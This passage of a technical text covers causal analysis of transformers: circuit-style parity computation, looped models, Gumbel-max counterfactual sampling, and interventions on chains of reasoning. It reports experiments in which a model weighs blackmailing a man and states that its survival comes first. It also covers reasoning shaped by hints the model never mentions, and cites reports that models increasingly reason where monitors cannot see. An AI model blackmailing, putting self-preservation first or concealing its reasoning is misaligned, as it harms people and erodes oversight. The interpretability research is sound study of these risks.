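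The two kinds of state give the same text in every ordinary run, but their results can differ under intervention. Suppose we overwrite h(4, 2) during the pass that chooses x(5). If the system stores keys and values, layer 3 keeps a key and a value computed from the altered vector, and every later token can use them. If the system recomputes the grid from the tokens, the next pass restores h(4, 2), so the intervention can affect later tokens only by changing x(5). An experimenter who overwrites activations during generation therefore has to report whether the system stored keys and values or recomputed the grid.

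### What the proofs of Turing completeness assume

Many papers prove that transformers are Turing complete, meaning that anything a Turing machine can compute, some transformer can compute too. Cui and colleagues object that most of these proofs don't concern a single transformer, because the context window, the numerical precision, or both grow with the text. In a 2024 construction by Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, the window holds n + t tokens after t steps on an input of length n, and the number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of n + t. Cui and colleagues list only two constructions with a growing window that use constant precision.

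They compare this with Boolean circuits, each of which handles inputs of one length. For any problem that a Turing machine can decide, there is a suitable circuit for each length, but the series of circuits is not a single device.

The unrolled graph of an endless generation needs the same two idealisations. The vector at position t has t parents in the layer below, so attention must accept any number of parents. Units must also take ever finer values as the sequence grows. Suppose a layer computes the share of 1s among the tokens so far. After 2,000 tokens there are 2,001 possible shares, so a unit limited to 1,000 values can't distinguish them all, and no later layer can recover the parity of the number of 1s from that unit alone.

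With a fixed window and fixed precision, the power of the system depends on the context manager:

- Some systems replace the contents of a full window with a short summary. Cui and colleagues prove that a Turing machine with a constant amount of memory can simulate them. Such a system can't check whether the two halves of a long text are identical. The window has only finitely many possible contents, so if the halves are long enough, two different first halves leave the same contents behind, and the system must then treat them alike.
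- Another manager treats the text as a queue. The transformer reads the N tokens at the front, the manager adds the chosen token at the back, and the front token drops out. With a window of only two tokens, this is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input.
- If the transformer can read and write an external memory, or add two tokens per step instead of one, the system can be Turing complete.

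In the queue system, the state is the entire queue, most of which is outside the transformer's window at any step. A causal model that contained only the transformer and its window would leave out the part that determines what the system can compute.

### Parity step by step and in pairs

Suppose a transformer has to compute the running parity of the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 in a single pass. Like the parity register, it could combine p(t−1) with x(t), handling one position per layer. In a longer sequence, position 100 would then have its answer after layer 99.

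A transformer could also combine the inputs in pairs. At layer 1, each position combines its own value with the value one place to the left. At layer 2, it combines the result with the value two places to the left, at layer 3 with the value four places to the left, and the distance keeps doubling at each layer. If there is no position that far to the left, the value stays the same. Position 100 then has its answer after layer 7.

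| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1 (inputs 1–2) | 1 (inputs 2–3) | 0 (inputs 3–4) |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 (inputs 1–3) | 1 (inputs 1–4) |

The bottom row contains all the running parities, but these values alone don't show how the transformer computes them. Position 4 combines the parity of inputs 1 and 2 with the parity of inputs 3 and 4, and doesn't use p(3). If we change p(3) at position 3, the answer at position 4 stays the same, whereas in the register it would flip.

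No other location for p(3) works. The only intermediate values that affect the answer at position 4 are the parities of the two pairs. Both parities are 0 for the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and for the inputs 0, 0, 1, 1, but p(3) is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. So p(3) is not a function of the two parities, and the step-by-step algorithm is not an abstraction of this computation. The two give the same answer for every input but use different intermediate variables.

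### Transformers that compose permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested which kind of algorithm language models learn for tracking the order of three or five objects. The model reads a sequence of permutations, or reorderings, and has to give the order of the objects after each one. Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each number of objects and mostly fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model.

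The researchers took two sequences that differ only in the first permutation. They ran the model on one of them, replaced the vectors at positions 1 to t in one layer with those from the other run, and measured how far the final answer moved towards the other run's answer. The replacement moves the answer only if it includes the position that carries the effect of the first permutation at that layer. With eight permutations, this position is 1, 2, 3 and 4 after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively if the model combines the permutations one at a time, but 1, 2, 4 and 8 if it combines them in pairs.

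Some of the models showed the doubling pattern. Others first computed whether the final order was an even or odd number of swaps away from the original, then worked out the rest with the doubling pattern. The first step takes only a few layers because a model can count the odd permutations all at once. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. The models that used the doubling pattern throughout generally did better on longer sequences.

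Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step computation. For sequences of 100, this is partly because Pythia-160M has 12 layers and can't do 99 compositions one layer at a time. It is more informative that the models did the compositions in pairs even for three objects, where a method with a constant number of layers exists. Li and colleagues also caution that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a given algorithm.

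### Tracking objects in boxes

In ordinary text, a state changes through sentences such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B track the contents of seven boxes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They trained linear classifiers on the vector at the last token before the answer. In CodeLlama, classifiers trained to predict which box contained an object were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects in the text. Classifiers trained to predict whether an object was in the box the question asked about were right almost 90 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. The earlier contents of that box also did not appear in lower layers than the final contents. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't update a list of boxes, but collects the relevant sentences all at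 once at the end.

The interventions are stronger evidence than a linear classifier, which can miss information that the network stores in another form. When a sentence removes an object, the model attaches a "removed" signal to the object's token. Erasing this signal made the model name the object again, but erasing the corresponding signal at the box number did not. The signal therefore marks an object as removed from everywhere, not from a particular box.

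Unlike a box-by-box update, this account predicts that if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat will disappear from Box 3. It did so in 84 per cent of cases with CodeLlama and 49 per cent with Llama. Erasing the signal in the best single layer brought the hat back in 66 per cent of these failures with CodeLlama and 59 per cent with Llama. The original test could not distinguish the two accounts because each object was in only one box.

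The larger model differs from the smaller one in more than scale. When the text removed an object and later put it back, CodeLlama left it out in 62 per cent of cases and Llama in only 1 per cent. Neither *Position*-style proofs of what a transformer can compute nor tests with a single change settle such questions. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) traces how models handle one swap between boxes and leaves longer chains of swaps to future work.

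### When the model writes the steps down

A transformer can also write each intermediate state as a token. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, it would generate 1, 1, 0, 1, computing each new token from only the previous one and the next input. Each running parity is then a separate variable, and the number of steps no longer depends on the number of layers. Transformers can provably simulate every finite automaton if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length and their precision grows logarithmically with it.

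Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, examined whether trained models do this. One of their tasks was to compose even permutations of five objects, of which there are 60. At each step they replaced the output of one component with its output on a different prompt. Nearly the same components were important at each step: the first MLP at the position of the next permutation and the late MLPs at the position of the latest written state.

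Each state can arise from 60 different pairs of a previous state and a permutation. Zhang, Du and colleagues assigned 90 per cent of the neurons in the last MLP to a particular resulting state. The model seems to look up the next state in a table spread over these neurons, and it uses the same table at every step.

The method also worked on sequences 100 times longer than the number of layers in the network. After training on sequences that used only some of the permutations, the transformer that wrote its states stayed accurate on sequences that mixed all of them, but an LSTM did not. The step-by-step algorithm that was missing from a single pass thus appears as a loop over tokens.

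### Models that reuse a block of layers

Looped language models repeat steps through depth, applying the same block of layers several times before they choose a token. Many have a few ordinary layers before the loop and a few after it. *LoopCD* (2026) gives the total depth as p + kd + l, for p layers before the loop, k layers in the block, d passes through it and l layers after it. Huginn has p = 2, k = 4 and l = 2, so 32 passes give it a depth of 132 with only eight different layers.

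Within one forward pass, a transformer that applies the same layers in a loop is a recurrent network whose state is the set of vectors at all positions. The text doesn't get longer as the loop runs. In the model from *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), only this state passes from one iteration of the loop to the next.

The number of passes can be a variable of the causal model. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) draws it at random for each training step and lets the user set it for each run. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth* also has a component that can choose the number, so when the computation stops can depend on the data, although the paper's experiments use fixed numbers. If the number varies, an unrolled graph needs enough copies of the block for the longest run, all with the same weights.

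### When each pass is a step

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained small looped transformers on permutation sequences like those above. The models solved the positions from left to right. How fast they did this depended on how many passes they had in training, as these medians for permutations of four objects show.

| Passes in training for n inputs | 2n | n | n/2 | n/4 |
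|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions solved per pass | 0.51 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

With n passes, the model composes one permutation per pass, like the step-by-step algorithm. Sharing weights therefore seems to favour this algorithm, although a looped model could also combine permutations in pairs.

Interventions support this description. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the vector at one position during one pass, the only other positions that changed were later ones that the model had not yet solved. One model restored the correct value at the replaced position within a pass, like the parity display that copies a hidden bit. In other models the wrong value stayed.

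Once the model has solved the last position, further passes are unnecessary. In 50 models trained on parity or on adding 1 to a binary number, skipping a single pass never changed a correct answer. This doesn't rule out that the loop performs steps, since the model may have finished them in the early passes. Extra passes can also reduce accuracy, which in one group of models with 32 inputs fell from 97 per cent after 16 passes to 78 per cent after 48.

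In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict where a walk of up to 15 steps would end on a cycle of 16 nodes, given the cycle's links in random order. A looped transformer, which repeated a four-layer block eight times, learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer transformer failed in all five runs with the same settings, but succeeded in four of five with a lower learning rate.

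Linear classifiers could read the nodes of the walk from the looped model's vectors in the right order. In most runs, a model with enough passes took about one step per pass, and a model with fewer passes than steps took several steps in one pass. The alignment between steps and passes depends on training, so an experimenter has to find it for each model.

Sesodia and colleagues then copied the vectors at the answer position from a run with the same cycle but a different start. Two of the three models finished the copied walk every time if the copy came after the second pass, and the third did so if it came after the sixth.

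A stricter test copies the vectors from a run with a different cycle. If the vectors contain only the current node, the receiving run should continue from that node along its own cycle. This happened in only one of five models with the four-layer block, and in none with a two-layer block repeated 16 times. The copied vectors probably carry more than the current node, which weakens the evidence from the successful copies that the model simply looks up the next node and repeats.

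### Later passes in language models

Nobody knows the correct value after each pass in a pretrained looped language model, so *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares what the layers do in successive passes of four such models. Each pass usually went through the same stages as a whole ordinary transformer, such as mixing information between tokens and then refining the prediction of the next one. Each layer's attention pattern in one pass resembled its pattern in the others. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports a similar cycle, in which the contribution of attention rises and falls with a period equal to the length of the block.

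In this sense later passes do the same job as earlier ones, but on vectors that the earlier passes have already improved. In Huginn, classifiers that predict answers to science questions from the vectors became much more accurate over the first ten or so passes and then stopped improving. In three of the four models, including Huginn, each layer's vectors settled to fixed values, so late passes changed almost nothing. A cyclic causal model could describe these fixed values, but not the passes that led to them.

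The fourth model, Ouro, never settled. When it ran for more passes than it had in training, its layers gradually took on different roles. To isolate the cause, Blayney and colleagues trained small models, using at most 16 passes, in which a number ρ scales the state carried from one pass to the next. With ρ = 0.25, the stages stayed the same for up to 128 passes. With ρ = 1, the vectors kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the trained range.

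A model that repeats the same stages doesn't necessarily perform one step of reasoning in each pass. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Huginn on arithmetic problems with two operations, such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the passes followed the calculation, the intermediate result 6 should become prominent in the vectors before the answer 7. In 67 problems that Huginn solved, both became prominent together in the first few passes, with the answer ahead. On school mathematics problems, Huginn scored 3.1 per cent with 4 passes and 4.9 with 32, and more passes, up to 256, didn't improve the score. It scored 24.9 per cent when it could write out its reasoning.

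Sesodia and colleagues suggest two reasons why Lu and colleagues found so little. First, Lu and colleagues read the vectors with Huginn's own output layers. The same method revealed every step in only a few of Sesodia and colleagues' models, even when trained classifiers could find the steps. Second, the number of passes varied during Huginn's training, so Huginn had no fixed number over which to spread the steps of a calculation. Neither explanation has been tested directly on Huginn. Sesodia and colleagues' models had a correct node to reach at every step, which ordinary text doesn't provide, and they don't claim that the same steps appear without it.

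## Counterfactuals about generated text

When a transformer samples its tokens at random, each choice depends partly on noise from outside the model. We can estimate how often a changed prompt leads to some answer by running the model many times and counting, but some questions are about one particular text. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a treasure island, and asked how the story would have gone if her name had been Maeve. If we change the name and let the model continue, the new story differs partly because of the name and partly because the model makes new random choices. To isolate the effect of the name, we have to reuse the noise from the original story, so the causal model needs a variable for the noise at each step.

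### A token as a score plus noise

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, proposed nearly the same causal model at about the same time. Both groups use the Gumbel-max construction, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, had applied to simulated medical decisions. Each step works as follows:

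1. The network computes a probability p for every possible next token.
2. Every token gets its own noise value, −ln(−ln v), where v is a random number between 0 and 1. Such values follow the standard Gumbel distribution.
3. The sampler adds each token's noise to its ln p and picks the token with the highest total.

This rule picks each token with the right probability. A token with probability p has a total below x with probability exp(−p·e⁻ˣ). The other tokens' totals are all below x with probability exp(−(1−p)·e⁻ˣ), because their probabilities add up to 1 − p. The probability density for the first token to win with a total of x is therefore p·e⁻ˣ·exp(−e⁻ˣ), which is p times the standard Gumbel density. So the token wins with probability p, and the winning total has the same distribution whichever token wins.

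Once we fix all the noise, the prompt determines the whole text. Ravfogel and colleagues represent the text as an endless sequence by repeating the end-of-text token forever after the text ends. They also treat the network's weights as variables, so we can ask what a text would have been if someone had edited the model.

### One step with three tokens

Suppose that a model names its favourite colour, with probabilities of 0.5 for blue, 0.3 for green and 0.2 for purple, and that it says blue. We want to know what it would have said after a prompt that mentions lavender, for which the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If nobody recorded the noise, we can draw noise that is consistent with the answer "blue":

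1. Draw the winning total from the standard Gumbel distribution. Say it is 0.80.
2. Draw the totals for green and purple from their own distributions, but accept only values below 0.80. Say they are 0.10 and −0.50.
3. Subtract each token's ln p from its total, which leaves the noise.

We then add the same noise to the new values of ln p.

| | Blue | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln p, original prompt | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
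| Total | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Recovered noise | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| ln p, new prompt | −1.61 | −1.20 | −0.69 |
| New total | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

With this noise, the model would have generated "purple". Other noise values are also consistent with "blue", so the full answer is a distribution: "blue" again with probability 0.40, "green" with 0.14 and "purple" with 0.46. For a longer text, we repeat the procedure at each step and feed the new tokens back into the network. If the new text is longer than the original, we sample new noise for the extra steps.

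Chatzi and colleagues record the noise instead of recovering it. Storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so they save the state of the random number generator at each step. Restarting the generator from its original seed would not work, because the new text branches off partway through and would get the noise from the first steps.

### What replayed noise reveals

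The replayed story about Maeve matches the original story about Lyra almost word for word for three sentences, and then the plots diverge. Lyra loses the treasure and her crew, while Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back. Changing the name altered the token probabilities enough to change the ending, even though the name has no obvious bearing on the plot.

In a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues took two language models' answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one token at a random place in each answer, and regenerated the rest twice, once with replayed noise and once with fresh noise. In both models, the text regenerated with replayed noise stayed closer to the original.

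Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to look for side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. The edited model put the museum in Rome in 54.6 per cent of cases and left it in Paris in the rest. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the Louvre's founder and founding date changed from a Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. They also replayed 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and these differed from the originals by a normalised edit distance of 10 to 15 per cent. Fresh noise would hide these changes, because two random continuations usually differ anyway.

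*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the method to education. It generates counterfactual versions of student writing by changing the model's input and replaying the recorded noise.

### Why the answer is not unique

Other samplers produce the same token probabilities but different counterfactuals. Inverse transform sampling, a common method, divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains a random point. If blue comes first, then green, then purple, blue covers 0 to 0.5 before the change. After it, blue covers 0 to 0.2 and green covers 0.2 to 0.5. The counterfactual keeps the same random point, so a run that gave blue can become green but never purple.

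| What the model would have said instead of "blue" | Blue | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Inverse transform, order blue, green, purple | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Inverse transform, order blue, purple, green | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Separate noise for each prompt | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

All four samplers have the same probabilities as each other, both before and after the change, so we can't tell them apart by running the model on different prompts and counting outputs. If we treat a fresh sample as the counterfactual, we assume the last row.

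Samplers with the same token probabilities can imply opposite counterfactuals. Suppose that two tokens, 0 and 1, each have probability 1/2 both before and after a change to the prompt. One sampler outputs a fair coin flip u, and another outputs u XOR s, where s is 0 for the old prompt and 1 for the new one. With u held fixed, the change to the prompt never changes the first sampler's token but always changes the second's.

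Oberst and Sontag narrow the choice with a condition called counterfactual stability. The observed outcome may change to another only if the intervention multiplies the other's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and we observe outcome 2. An intervention changes the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Inverse transform sampling in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 switches to outcome 3, although outcome 3 has become less likely and outcome 2 is as likely as before. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it switches to outcome 4. Gumbel-max satisfies the condition, so it never switches to outcome 3. It keeps outcome 2 with probability 0.77 and otherwise switches to outcome 4.

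Gumbel-max is not the only stable sampler. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) describes a family of samplers that use a whole table of Gumbel values for each draw, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that some alternatives are also stable. They defend their choice of Gumbel-max with a model of human decisions that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In this model, every option has a score, independent noise from one common distribution is added to each score, and the option with the highest total is chosen. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives the probabilities that language models compute from their scores. This justifies the choice for anyone who accepts Thurstone's model, but Ravfogel and colleagues themselves call the argument mostly an appeal to precedent.

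We don't need such an argument for text generated by a known program, because we can read its sampler's code. Chatzi and colleagues built Gumbel-max into their sampler, so their replays describe what their system would have done. If a program uses inverse transform sampling, its counterfactuals depend on the order of the tokens in its vocabulary, even if that order is arbitrary. If we have only the text, a Gumbel replay is correct on the assumption that something like Gumbel-max produced it.

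The choice of noise model can also affect conclusions about bias. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 generate fictional census records for 114 people, in which men and women had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the record with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Over many such records, the average change in income depends only on the token probabilities, so any noise model would give the same average, but the share of people whose income stays exactly the same depends on the noise model.

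### Three ways to change a step of reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers want to know which steps matter. We can treat each sentence as a variable and intervene on it in three ways.

| Intervention | Where the new sentence comes from | Noise afterwards | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | we write it or copy it from another text | fresh | How does this sentence change the chance of each answer? |
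| Resampling | the model draws it after the same preceding text | fresh | How would the chances change if the model had taken another likely path? |
| Replaying | either source | the original noise | Would this particular run have ended differently? |

Only replaying depends on the noise model. Editing and resampling are both pulse interventions. A transformer's state is its token sequence, so a sentence has the same effect on the later text whether we type it or the model samples it. But an edit may insert a sentence that the model would almost never write at that point, much as an intervention on a network can set neurons to values that no input produces.

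### How much single sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences per solution. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that replaced it with a newly sampled one. They discarded replacements similar in meaning to the original and measured how much the distribution of final answers changed.

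Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than sentences that did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranks the calculations highest. The rankings differ because the answer may depend on a calculation that follows almost inevitably from an earlier plan. If we resample the sentence containing the calculation, the model usually does the calculation anyway.

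One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each. Sentence 13 of its reasoning introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. The chance of a correct answer fell over the preceding sentences and jumped at sentence 13. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this jump, because it had not yet done the conversion.

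Bogdan and colleagues also estimated arrows between sentences by blocking all attention from later tokens to one sentence and measuring how the predictions of later tokens changed. In the same solution, sentence 12, which decides to recheck the answer of 20, had a strong effect on sentence 43, where the model notices that 19 and 20 disagree, and on sentence 66, where it explains the mistake. These estimates correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the correlation averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some difference is expected because blocking attention aims to measure direct effects, while resampling includes indirect ones. But blocking attention also puts the network in a condition that did not occur in training.

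Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared editing with resampling in *Thought Branches*. In their main scenario, a model can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These were handwritten, or taken from other models or from the same model in other contexts. They compared them with sentences obtained by resampling the model at that point until it produced one with the intended meaning.

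| Effect on the text right after the insertion, blackmail scenario | None | Acknowledged | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The inserted sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as the resampled ones, but their effects on the final decision clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. So a model can react to an inserted sentence and then return to its earlier plan, and researchers who only edit text may wrongly conclude that the written reasoning hardly matters.

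A model can also restate an idea after we remove it. Macar and colleagues resampled again whenever the removed content came back, and counted the rounds until it did not return. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed the decision. The divergence between the two distributions of outcomes, which is 0 if they are identical, was about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences had larger effects. Repeated resampling is closer to a sustained intervention than to a pulse, and it favours the planning sentences somewhat, since a run that never states a plan to blackmail will seldom end in blackmail.

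They also tested influences that the text never mentions. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 questions on which the hint worked but the model's reasoning didn't mention it. They pasted the first sentences of this reasoning after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small decisions in the reasoning. For example, the word "Wait", which often starts a correction, appeared 30 per cent less often in the hinted reasoning.

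### Graphs of tokens and sentences

We can get a causal graph of tokens alone by leaving out every vector inside the network. Each token's mechanism is then a whole forward pass over the earlier tokens, plus the noise. This coarse model is legitimate, and it is exact for changes to the text. But every token can depend on all earlier ones, so a reasoning text of 4,208 tokens, the average in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, has almost 8.9 million possible arrows.

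Merging tokens into sentences leaves about 10,000 possible arrows for a text of 144 sentences. The sentence boundaries vary between runs, so sentence 13 may start at token 300 in one text and token 350 in another. This is harmless as long as we can find the boundaries with a simple rule, such as looking for full stops. Merging sentences with similar meanings is riskier, because small differences in wording can change the later text, as the change from Lyra to Maeve did. A graph whose nodes are meanings is therefore an approximation, and we have to check how well it predicts the results of new interventions.

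Neither graph contains the computation inside a forward pass. If a transformer computes a parity in a single pass, the token graph only has arrows from the inputs to the answer, so we can't use it to find out whether the network combined the inputs one at a time or in pairs, or to predict the effect of overwriting a vector inside the network.

Models now do more of their work in this hidden part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. In one of the tests, described in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems of about 6 minutes this way.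 OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity (more accurate prediction of text) and to some changes in network architecture. As this ability grows, a graph of tokens or sentences will still predict the effects of changing the text, but it will contain fewer of the steps that produce the answer.
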